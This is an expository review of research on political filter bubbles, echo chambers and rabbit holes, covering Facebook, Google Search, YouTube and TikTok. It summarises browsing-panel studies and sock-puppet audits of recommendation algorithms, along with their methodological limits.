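Scoring whole websites can also hide differences in what people read. A Democrat and a Republican may both read the *New York Times*, but one may see columns by the liberal Paul Krugman while the other sees columns by the conservative Bret Stephens. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) scored the slant of about a million articles that roughly 100 American outlets published in 2019. It used a language model trained on 3,033 articles that human raters had scored from very left-wing to very right-wing. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

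They combined these scores with Facebook's counts of how many people on each side had seen and clicked on each article. The gap between the average article Republicans read and the average article Democrats read was 89% as large as the gap between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When they gave every article its outlet's average score instead, the gap was about a third smaller.

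The articles that appeared in users' feeds accounted for 83% of this gap, so users' clicks added fairly little. A feed depends on the user's friends and followed pages as well as the algorithm, so the 83% can't all be attributed to the algorithm. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that if feeds had simply reflected what friends shared, the gap in what people saw would still have been at least 60% of its actual size, which leaves at most 40% for ranking, followed pages and everything else. Similarly, in the 2014 figures, most of the cross-cutting news that liberals didn't see was absent from their friends' posts.

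Braghieri and colleagues also used a browsing panel to compare news reading through social media with news reading through outlets' homepages. The gap was only slightly larger when people started a browsing session on social media than when they went straight to a homepage. For homepage visits, it came almost entirely from people choosing different outlets, while on social media people also read different articles from the same outlet. Social media may therefore have changed how people came to read congenial news more than how much of it they read. But people may use the two routes in different moods or for different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a feed.

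Other work with Facebook's link data suggests that algorithm changes can matter. In a working paper, Callum Shaw used data from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how strongly one political group's sharing predicts what other groups see. Shaw found that homophily, here the tendency of news to circulate among people with the same politics, rose by 117% at the time of an algorithm update. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) identifies two points at which the ideological gap widened and discusses whether two news feed updates were responsible. The timing is suggestive, but elections and news events also change what people share.

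### How viewers reach extreme videos on YouTube

Most browsing studies of YouTube have looked for rabbit holes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used Nielsen's records of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on desktop computers between January 2016 and December 2019. They sorted 974 political channels into six categories, from far left to far right. One category, "anti-woke", was for channels that mainly opposed progressive ideas about issues such as identity and race.

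Few people watched much far-right content. In an average month, far-right channels dominated the political viewing of about 0.05% of users. But far-right channels' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, and anti-woke channels' share rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

To find out whether recommendations led to this viewing, Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at the page each person had visited just before a far-right video. In 36% of cases it was another YouTube video, where the person could have followed a recommendation, and in 41% it was an outside website. For left-wing channels, the previous page was another video in 40% of cases, so recommendations don't seem to have played a special part in far-right viewing. Recommendations could account for more than 36% of far-right views, though, because another 8% started from YouTube's homepage, which also recommends videos,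 and the method could miss recommendations opened in other browser tabs.

If recommendations pushed people towards the far right, far-right videos should become more common late in a session and in longer sessions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found neither. However, 80% of sessions had only one video, and a slow change over months wouldn't be visible within a session, so the monthly records are more useful. About 4% of people who mainly watched right-wing channels in one month mainly watched far-right ones in the next, compared with 2% for anti-woke channels and 1% for centrist channels.

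People who mainly watched far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right news sites. This suggests that they were already interested in far-right content when they came to YouTube, though YouTube could also have sparked that interest in some of them, who then pursued it elsewhere. Using YouTube could also increase far-right viewing over time. After people watched four far-right videos in one session, their daily viewing of such videos rose by about 31 seconds more than that of similar people who never watched more than one per session. Hosseinmardi and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people who watch four in one session may already have been more interested.

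These records don't include the recommendations that viewers ignored. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American adults used a browser extension that saved a copy of the page whenever they watched a YouTube video. About 15% of them watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, a category similar to anti-woke, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

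Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels, and subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels. Only 39% of people who watched an alternative channel, and 52% of those who watched an extremist channel, watched one they subscribed to. Many people watched these videos without subscribing, but they spent very little time on them. Outside pages led to 52% of views of alternative channels and 47% of views of extremist channels, compared with 42% for mainstream news channels. Viewers of both alternative and extremist channels tended to have scored highly for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey, two years before the study.

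YouTube matched its recommendations to what people were watching. On videos from alternative channels, 48% of recommendations were for other alternative videos, while such recommendations were very rare on mainstream news videos. This is evidence that the algorithm favours congenial content, but the viewer had already chosen the video that prompted the recommendations.

To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each in addition to the ones before:

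| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

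So rabbit holes were rare, but less so when counted per person than per video. If the same rate held among 100 million users, 3 million would have had one within about five months. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. Their definition also leaves out people who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content, and reported that watch time from recommendations of such content fell by half. Chen and colleagues therefore can't rule out that rabbit holes were more common before the change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied those earlier years and found no drift towards the far right within sessions, but they had no record of what YouTube recommended.

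### Google results and the links people choose

Pariser's story about two friends who searched for "BP" raised the possibility that Google shows different news to different political camps. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this with American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections. A browser extension saved the search results shown to 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited.

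Each news site has a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared the site, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

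In 2020, strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw Google results that differed on this scale by little more than the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* do. Users' search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained these small differences. But even after accounting for search terms, strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did, while strong Democrats didn't differ significantly from independents.

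Robertson and colleagues conclude that people see and read partisan news on Google Search mainly because of their own choices. The comparison between results shown and results followed supports this. The figures for all browsing are weaker evidence, because people may have reached some of those sites through Facebook or another ranked feed. The study also scored whole websites, so it would miss Google showing Republicans and Democrats different articles from the same newspaper. Still, it is direct evidence against a large political filter bubble in Google's results in those years.

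### How many people have one-sided news diets

Surveys suggest that most people don't get their online news from only one political side. Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen (2021), in *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers*, surveyed people in seven countries and estimated that about 5% of internet news users were in a left-wing or right-wing echo chamber. In every country, more people read no online news at all than were in these echo chambers. A summary by the Renew Democracy Initiative, an American advocacy group, gives a higher rate of close to 10% for the United States, 2% in left-wing and 5% in right-wing echo chambers for Britain, and 3% in total for Israel. A review by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gives 6–8% for Britain.

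These estimates depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, report separate results for people who get at least 50% and at least 75% of their news from highly partisan sources. Surveys also rely on memory. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* points out that people exaggerate how much news they read and struggle to recall news they reached through social media or a search engine. A survey can ask about only a handful of outlets, so it may miss small partisan sites.

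Some of the 5% may have chosen one-sided outlets themselves. The figure could also understate filter bubbles, because if Maria's feed showed her only liberal articles from a wide range of newspapers, a survey would record her news diet as balanced. The estimates are several years old, and social media have become more important since. Braghieri and colleagues cite figures showing that about 54% of American adults got news through social media in 2025, the first time that more did so than through television.

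### Gaps in the records

Browsing panels miss most of what people do on their phones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that 40% of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20% in the desktop panel, but the researchers had no detailed records of what the phone users watched. Browser extensions capture recommendations and search results, but they depend on volunteers. Fewer than a third of the 4,000 people Chen and colleagues surveyed installed the extension. People who watch a lot of extremist video may be especially reluctant to let a university record what they watch.

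Platform logs cover far more people, but researchers need the company's cooperation to use them. Facebook employed and funded the researchers who conducted the 2015 study, and they reported that it had placed no restrictions on them beyond its data policy and ethics review. They published aggregate data, but outsiders couldn't check the work against the original logs. Facebook later gave academics a large dataset on links through a programme called Social Science One, after adding random noise to protect users' privacy. Messing, the programme's technical lead, came to think that this arrangement was unsuitable for ground-breaking research. Braghieri and colleagues could still use the data despite the noise because they averaged over thousands of articles. But the dataset includes only links that people had publicly shared about 100 times or more, and 22% of their articles met that threshold.

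For the 2020 election project, outside academics worked with Meta's researchers. Messing had recommended this arrangement while still at Facebook, and wanted the researchers to register their plans in advance so that the company couldn't influence which results they published. Even so, the academics depended on Meta for access to its records.

The method may also be harder to use on newer feeds. In 2014, Bakshy and colleagues could compare what a user saw with what the user's friends had shared. González-Bailón and Lazer note that since 2020 Facebook has added posts that its algorithm selects and no friend shared. Friends' posts can't serve as the benchmark for these.

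## Sock-puppet audits of YouTube

If a person's browsing record is full of conservative videos, they may have picked them from a balanced list of recommendations, or YouTube may have recommended little else. To find out which, researchers can replace the viewer with a sock puppet, an automated account that imitates a user, and record what YouTube recommends. The sock puppet clicks according to a fixed rule rather than personal preference. If two sock puppets differ only in the videos they have watched, any systematic difference between their recommendations must come from how YouTube responds to those histories.

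### How an audit works

A typical audit has five steps, and the researchers' choices at each step can distort the result.

1. The researchers set up a clean browser or a new account for each sock puppet. YouTube can personalise recommendations without a login, by using cookies. But a new account, logged in or not, lacks the years of searches, subscriptions and viewing behind a real person's recommendations.
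2. They train each sock puppet by having it watch videos from one political side. Most people also watch music, sport or cookery, so an all-political history probably produces a more political feed than they would get. Viewing time may matter too, because a person who leaves a video after 30 seconds has often lost interest in it.
3. They record the recommendations on the homepage, beside a video, or both. The homepage depends more on the viewing history, and the list beside a video depends more on that video, so an audit of only one can miss what happens on the other.
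4. They make the sock puppet follow a rule for the next click, such as always taking the top recommendation. This reveals where YouTube leads someone who never makes a choice, but real viewers ignore most recommendations.
5. They score the political slant of each recommended video. If they score whole channels, an interview with a socialist on a conservative channel counts as conservative. If they score videos by who shares them, a baking video can count as conservative because conservatives like it.

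### The early dispute

The writer Zeynep Tufekci was among the first to suggest, in 2018, that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026). The first large audits tested this idea, so they focused more on rabbit holes than on filter bubbles.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) compared 68 ordinary media channels with 281 channels from three political communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects. The "alt-lite" entertained white nationalist ideas but denied being white supremacist. The "alt-right" was openly racist, and the researchers treated its videos as the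 extreme content.

"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" had no viewing records, so it used 72 million comments to track people between communities. It took people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder communities, the Intellectual Dark Web and the alt-lite, and looked for them among 2018 commenters. Of those it found, about 12% had commented on an alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had started on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder communities.

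The comments suggest that people moved towards extreme channels, but not that recommendations caused the move. To examine the recommendations, Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million of them between May and July 2019, without logging in, and simulated a viewer who clicked on them at random for five steps. YouTube also suggested related channels on each channel's page. A simulated viewer who started in the alt-lite reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts by following those channel suggestions, and about once in 2,000 by following video recommendations. Even that overstates the risk, because the simulation left out more than three quarters of the recommendations, those that led to channels outside the sample.

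Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, came to the opposite conclusion about radicalisation. They sorted 816 political channels into groups and recorded the recommendations that YouTube gave an anonymous visitor. They estimated how often viewers saw recommendations for each channel by multiplying a video's views by ten recommendations per view and by the share of those recommendations that led to the channel. On balance, recommendations led viewers away from niche channels and towards mainstream outlets such as CNN and Fox News. Conspiracy and white nationalist channels received almost no recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for the claim that YouTube keeps viewers in a bubble. For example, 51% of recommendations from centrist and left-leaning mainstream channels led to other channels in that group.

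They also objected to the use of comments, because very few viewers comment and those who do may be attacking the video. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 random comments from the three communities and found only five that criticised the video, so hostile comments probably don't explain the migration. The objection that few viewers comment is harder to answer, since those who do may be much more committed than those who only watch.

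Both teams found that few video recommendations led to the far right, but neither used an account with a viewing history, which weakened both audits. Sancho McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, pointed out that Ledwich and Zaitsev's results apply only to people who are new to YouTube. Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated this objection, arguing that YouTube was unlikely to use very different criteria for people who log in. But they also reported that, in their own experience, recommendations became more tailored with each video watched. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that personalisation could completely change the results. A filter bubble is by definition a product of personalisation, so neither audit could have detected one.

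### A hundred thousand trained sock puppets

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) divided 100,000 sock puppets into five political groups, from very left to very right. They gave each sock puppet a viewing history by having it watch 100 random videos that matched its group's politics, for 30 seconds each. The sock puppets were not logged in, because YouTube requires a phone number for each new account, so YouTube had to personalise through cookies.

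To score a video, the researchers found the people who had tweeted a link to it and counted how many well-known partisan accounts those people followed. If L is the number of very left accounts and R the number of very right ones,

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

For example, if the people who shared a video followed 10 very left accounts and 30 very right ones, its slant is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. Scores above 0.6 count as very right and scores from 0.2 to 0.6 as right, with matching ranges for the left. The researchers scored a video only if its sharers followed more than 12 such accounts.

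After the training, they recorded each sock puppet's homepage. The table shows what the two most partisan groups received in the first position and in the first eight positions, which is about what a viewer sees without scrolling.

| Homepage recommendations | Very left, first | Very left, first eight | Very right, first | Very right, first eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the sock puppet's own category | 58% | 34% | 66% | 48% |
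| From its side as a whole | 77% | 57% | 82% | 69% |
| From the other side | 16% | 23% | 8% | 14% |

This is strong evidence for the first component claim, that the algorithm favours congenial content. The sock puppets were identical apart from the videos they had watched, and their homepages differed accordingly. YouTube also recommended channels that the sock puppets hadn't watched. In a smaller test, Haroon and colleagues trained about 30 sock puppets only on videos from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. The top recommendation was almost always left-leaning, but only 23 of 184 homepage recommendations came from MSNBC. Sock puppets trained on Fox News showed the same pattern on the right. The recommender had apparently learned to distinguish something close to political sides without explicit political labels.

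The evidence for the third claim, that the slant grows with use, is much weaker. The researchers recorded the homepage only after the training, so they couldn't see whether it had become more one-sided between the tenth video and the hundredth. Instead, they tested for growth using YouTube's "up next" recommendations. Each sock puppet started from a random training video and followed these recommendations for 20 steps, and the researchers measured what happened in three ways.

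The first measure was the share of congenial videos. For very right sock puppets, the share of very right recommendations was 70% above its starting level after one step and 37% above it after 20. For very left sock puppets, the share of very left recommendations stayed roughly flat. Haroon and colleagues interpreted the right-wing pattern as pointing to a further increase. But the share was highest after one step, which looks more like a jump than steady growth. The random starting video often came from another part of the political spectrum, so the jump may partly be YouTube returning to what the sock puppet usually watched.

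The second measure was extremity. The average slant of very left recommendations moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of very right ones from 0.77 to 0.79. These changes are tiny, but the measure could change only a little because it covers only videos already in the most extreme categories, where scores range from 0.6 to 1 in absolute value.

The third measure best supports the idea of growth. Haroon and colleagues checked recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels taken from Ribeiro and colleagues and from Ledwich and Zaitsev's project. The share of recommendations leading to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell. The fall may not be real, because the lists covered fewer of the channels that came up late in the sequence. By the end, 36% of the sock puppets had received at least one such recommendation.

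The 36% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the lists are very broad. They cover the QAnon conspiracy movement and white nationalists, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web. A clip from Joe Rogan's podcast therefore counts the same as a video by a neo-Nazi. The figure also varied surprisingly little with politics, at 40% for very right sock puppets and 32% for centrist ones. If YouTube recommends the same kind of channel to centrists almost as often as to the far right, a filter bubble that matches each viewer's politics can't explain most of this exposure.

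### A tilt to the right

Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube's algorithm may have a right-wing bias. Very right sock puppets had the most congenial homepages, were the only ones whose share of congenial videos rose clearly along the sequence, and received the most problematic recommendations (22,146, compared with 17,374 for the very left). Centrist sock puppets got a right or very right video in first place 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. Sock puppets trained on equal numbers of very left and very right videos received mostly right-leaning recommendations.

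An earlier version of the same audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), made the stronger claim that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content". The published article describes the changes in extremity as too small to matter. Both versions used the same number of training videos, so the difference seems to come from the analysis and wording rather than a new experiment. The matching number also means that the training took place in 2022 at the latest.

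In the earlier version, the team also tested a program they wrote that detects when a user's recommendations have become one-sided and then plays other videos in the background while the user is away. This made the recommendations more balanced, although it worked less well for right-leaning sock puppets. Viewing history therefore affects the slant of recommendations rather than only correlating with it.

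### How fast an account leaves partisan content

If a filter bubble traps people, an account that has watched only one political side's videos should have trouble getting recommendations for anything else. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, tested this with 360 bots. Unlike the earlier sock puppets, each bot had its own Google account and phone number. The bots ran on 36 phones between 13 December 2022 and 3 January 2023, and all posed as American men in their thirties.

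Each bot first watched 30 videos from one of six political classes: far left, left, centre, "anti-woke", right or far right. The homepage adapted after a single video, with left-wing videos making up 78% of the left bots' political recommendations and far-right videos making up 50% of the far-right bots'. Ibrahim and colleagues included only homepages where they had political labels for at least half of the videos, so these figures don't describe a whole feed.

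The bots then watched 30 videos from a different class. A bot had escaped its old class once the new class made up more of its recommendations than the old one and continued to do so. The average number of videos this took depended heavily on the direction:

| Switch | Videos needed | Opposite switch | Videos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left to left | 2 | Left to far left | 27 |
| Far right to far left | 2 | Far left to far right | 29 |
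| Right to left | 1 | Left to right | More than 30 |

Finally, the bots watched 30 videos in a row, each time choosing the one at the top of their homepage. Most of those that had begun in the centre returned there, and the fewest bots stayed on the far left and far right. This is evidence against a rabbit hole on the homepage and against the claim that the slant grows with use, at least over 30 videos. But the asymmetry in the table fits a filter bubble for some users, since a left-wing account could watch 30 right-wing videos in a row and still get mostly left-wing recommendations.

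Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that YouTube leans left, the opposite of what Haroon and colleagues found. Popularity could explain part of this lean. The left class includes late-night comedy shows and had more views than any other class, so a recommender that favoured popular videos would look left-wing. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the number of videos in each class, but this doesn't account for how many people watched them. But popularity doesn't explain the results at the extremes, because far-right videos were more numerous than far-left ones and had more views. The team also checked whether YouTube might be avoiding false news, and found hardly any false news in any class.

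The two audits took place at different times and used different kinds of account. Haroon and colleagues scored each video's slant by its audience on Twitter, while Ibrahim and colleagues relied on labels for whole channels. I would not treat either result as a general statement about YouTube's politics.

### Real accounts with fixed rules

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, combined fixed clicking rules with real viewing histories. In autumn 2020, they asked American YouTube users to install a browser extension and click through recommendations on their own accounts. According to the team's Brookings article, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, each of 527 users started from one of 25 assigned videos and followed a rule, such as always clicking on the third recommendation, for 20 steps. The researchers estimated each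 video's slant with a model trained on which political Reddit forums had shared which videos.

By the end, liberals and conservatives were getting slightly different recommendations. Brown and colleagues concluded that the algorithm pushed users into mild echo chambers, by which they meant something close to a filter bubble. They also looked for rabbit holes, which they defined as recommendations that had become both unusually narrow and more partisan than 95% of all recommendations in the study. They found rabbit holes for 14 users, or about 3%.

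The published version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), changes the main conclusion. It covers 1,639 users from the same autumn, some of whom could click on whatever interested them most. Republicans in this group got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users, but the difference disappeared among users who followed a rule. The team now attributes the mild echo chambers mainly to what users choose. It grouped users by ideology in the 2022 version and by party in the 2026 one, which may account for some of the change.

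In both groups, the slant of the video on the screen strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, and the influence of earlier videos faded after about two. I think "user behaviour" is therefore an incomplete explanation. A Republican who clicks on a conservative video gets more conservative recommendations because YouTube matches its suggestions to that video. If YouTube recommended videos at random, the same click would have no such effect. The user's choice and the algorithm's matching together produce the difference, and Brown and colleagues warn that the two are closely intertwined.

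This result can be reconciled with the partisan homepages that Haroon and colleagues found. Brown and colleagues studied the recommendations shown with a video, and they assigned the first video at random. Haroon and colleagues also found more personalisation on the homepage than along the "up next" sequence. Most real viewing histories are less one-sided than 100 political videos from one camp, so they give the recommender less evidence of a user's politics.

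Users of every political leaning also drifted towards moderately conservative videos, within a narrowing range. The drift was larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives in the 2022 version. The filter bubble hypothesis doesn't predict this kind of narrowing, because it moved Democrats away from their own politics. According to Brookings, the researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm favoured conservative videos or YouTube had more of them. The same doubt applies to the right-wing tilt in Haroon and colleagues' audit.

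### The missing viewer

An audit measures what YouTube recommends to an account with a given history, but not what a person with that history would have watched without the recommendations. Very right videos filled 48% of the first eight places on the homepages of very right sock puppets. If a real person with the same history would otherwise have used searches and subscriptions to fill 90% of her viewing with such videos, YouTube's recommendations would have made her viewing more varied, but if she would have chosen only 20%, they would have made it narrower. The sock puppet's homepage is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether users see less variety than they would without the algorithm, which is the second component claim.

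Ribeiro made a related criticism of Haroon and colleagues' audit in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023). He praised its scale and quality, but warned that its sock puppets lacked real user histories and, unlike real people, followed recommendations blindly. Haroon and colleagues accept that their results describe what would happen if users followed the recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations lead to 70% of the videos people watch. But people still choose among recommendations, and Chen and colleagues found that most views of extremist channels in the second half of 2020 came from subscribers.

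Researchers can compare YouTube's recommendations with a real person's choices by training a bot on that person's history and then letting it follow only recommendations. The Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People* reports that such bots watched less partisan content on average than the people did.

### YouTube since the audits

In early 2019, YouTube announced that it would cut recommendations of borderline content, such as videos claiming that the earth is flat or making blatantly false claims about 9/11. The Markup, an American news outlet, reported that the videos would stay on the site. The cut came before Ribeiro and colleagues began collecting recommendations in May 2019, and well before the audits with trained sock puppets or real users, so we can't use these audits to determine whether YouTube was worse when Tufekci wrote about it. Ribeiro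 and colleagues acknowledged that YouTube might have promoted alt-right videos more widely in the past. Their comment data cover those years but don't show how people found the videos.

Nobody can run the missing audit now, because YouTube doesn't publish its old recommendations. Even its old videos have become hard to find through official channels. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested the search tool that YouTube provides for researchers and software developers by running eleven searches every week for six months. The number of videos they could find from a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on YouTube. Identical searches also returned different videos at different times. They judged the tool inadequate for robust research.

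This makes it harder to assemble a complete set of political videos for training, or to repeat an old audit with the same kind of material, but audits are still possible because sock puppets can read recommendations directly from the page. Haroon and colleagues built a website to publish the daily recommendations of left, moderate and right sock puppets, so that people could see when the algorithm changed. The most recent data from the audits described here come from mid-2023, when Ibrahim and colleagues repeated part of their experiment and again found that recommendations pulled away from the far right more strongly than from the far left.

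## Sock-puppet audits of TikTok and X

A sock puppet that watches whatever comes next imitates a TikTok user better than a YouTube viewer, who can pick from a list, search or open a subscribed channel. TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page, plays one video at a time. The user can influence the next video, for example by liking the current one or swiping away, but can't choose it. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) call this "indirect" agency, in contrast to the "direct" agency of someone who picks the next video on YouTube.

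TikTok can personalise the feeds of users who follow no one, because it uses the time they spend on each video as a signal. Watch time may not be the strongest signal, though. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) cites Boeker and Urman's finding that following accounts changed a TikTok feed most, then liking videos, then watch time. When Yan and Wu trained accounts only by having them watch partisan videos, TikTok barely adapted to the accounts' politics. Other auditors succeeded with watching alone, using up to 400 videos per account. An audit's results therefore depend partly on how strongly its accounts signal their interests.

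### Narrowing to a topic or to a side

A feed can narrow to one subject and still show both sides of it. Suppose politics grows from 10% to 70% of Maria's TikTok feed, and half of the political videos are Republican. Her feed has become less varied, but it isn't a political filter bubble, because it doesn't favour her side.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, measured these two kinds of narrowing separately. They used 68 new accounts posing as Americans aged 18 to 24. The polarising topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the belief that the earth is flat. Each account took one side of one topic, except for four that took both sides of US politics. Cooking served as a neutral comparison.

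Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos to the end, liking and bookmarking them. After a day's pause, it spent about an hour a day on the For You page, usually for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to classify whether it suited the account. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that did, and skipped the rest after a second or two. In tests against human labels, the model identified a video's topic correctly at least 95% of the time and its side at least 90%.

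Half of the one-sided accounts also trained on cooking. Videos that matched their interests soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. A second round of 25 polarising videos, three days later, changed little. The other half trained only on their polarising topic, though they still liked any cooking video that appeared. The table shows how many videos on each topic TikTok recommended to the eight accounts assigned to that topic.

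| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics rose quickly after the first day and stayed ahead of cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking led after five days |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few vaccine videos early on, then mostly cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost no climate videos at any point |

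TikTok recommended about 43 political videos per account per day, but almost nothing about climate change. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity can't fully explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both very common. Moderation may explain some of it. The team found that TikTok often refused searches about climate change, so the company may also have kept such videos out of feeds. The audit's design also favoured cooking, because the accounts liked every cooking video but liked polarising videos only if they took the account's side.

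On US politics, accounts received mostly political videos from the side they were trained on, whether left-wing or right-wing. The number of matching videos did not differ significantly between the two sides. This supports the claim that the algorithm favours content that fits a user's views. But the balance between left-wing and right-wing videos stayed roughly stable over the 15 days, which counts against the claim that the slant grows with use.

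The evidence for a bubble was weaker on the other topics. Accounts posing as flat-earth believers received mostly videos that supported that belief, but accounts posing as vaccine opponents received only about two videos on vaccination in 15 days, too few for a rabbit hole to form.

The four accounts that liked both sides of US politics received mostly left-wing videos. The left-wing share of their political recommendations rose from about 85% to 90% over nine days. The accounts' preferences can't explain this lean, because the accounts treated both sides alike. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the lean may reflect events in the United States in January 2026, when they ran these accounts.

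### The order of the comments

TikTok also ranks the comments below a video, and users can't switch to a chronological order. Two people could therefore watch the same video and get different impressions of what others think of it. To test this, Yan and Wu trained ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning accounts in April 2025. Each account searched for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each, every day for three days.

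The researchers checked whether TikTok's recommendations matched each account's intended leaning. They collected the recommendations without playing the videos, so that the check wouldn't affect the feed. An account passed if more than 35% of the videos were political and videos from its own side outnumbered those from the other. Seventeen passed, four of them after extra training. For the left-leaning accounts, 45% of recommended videos were left-leaning and 5% right-leaning. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% left-leaning. Dropping the three accounts that failed raises these figures a little, but not enough to explain such a large gap. The check is therefore good evidence that TikTok's feed favoured videos that matched an account's leaning.

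The accounts then opened 65 election videos that came from politically neutral channels and had comments from both sides. The top ten comments were nearly the same for every account. Yan and Wu measured the difference between two lists as the number of comments that appeared in only one list, divided by the number of distinct comments across both. Two lists of ten that differ in one comment score 0.18. The average was below 0.08, so most pairs of accounts must have seen the same ten comments.

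The order differed more. For each video, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn one account's list into another's, and ranked all pairs of accounts from most to least similar. They then calculated

R = (mean rank of cross-side pairs − mean rank of same-side pairs) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every cross-side pair differs more than every same-side pair, and close to 0 if political leaning makes no difference. It was near 0 for the typical video but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of them.

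Left- and right-leaning accounts can see comments in a different order without either seeing more of its own side's comments near the top. Of the 14 videos with the strongest effect, only five had enough comments from both sides to test whether the order favored an account's own side, and all five came from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top than left-leaning accounts did. The results for left-leaning comments were inconsistent. On one video, right-leaning accounts were more likely than left-leaning ones to see a left-leaning comment in fourth place. The researchers tested ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment, and a few of those 100 comparisons would look significant by chance. They present this analysis as exploratory, and it is weak evidence for a filter bubble in the comments.

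### A partisan skew before the 2024 election

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a Republican lean on TikTok, having earlier found a left-wing lean on YouTube. They set up 21 new accounts every week from 30 April to early November 2024, each on its own phone that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos from one party's supporters, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three accounts a week skipped the partisan videos, to represent people without a particular interest in politics. Some runs failed because TikTok detected the bots or the internet connection broke. The team also lost weeks of data from Texas because nobody was available to fix the phones, according to its account of the project, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential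 Election of Our Lives*. The researchers kept 323 of 567 runs.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos favourable to the other side. Most of this second difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts received anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

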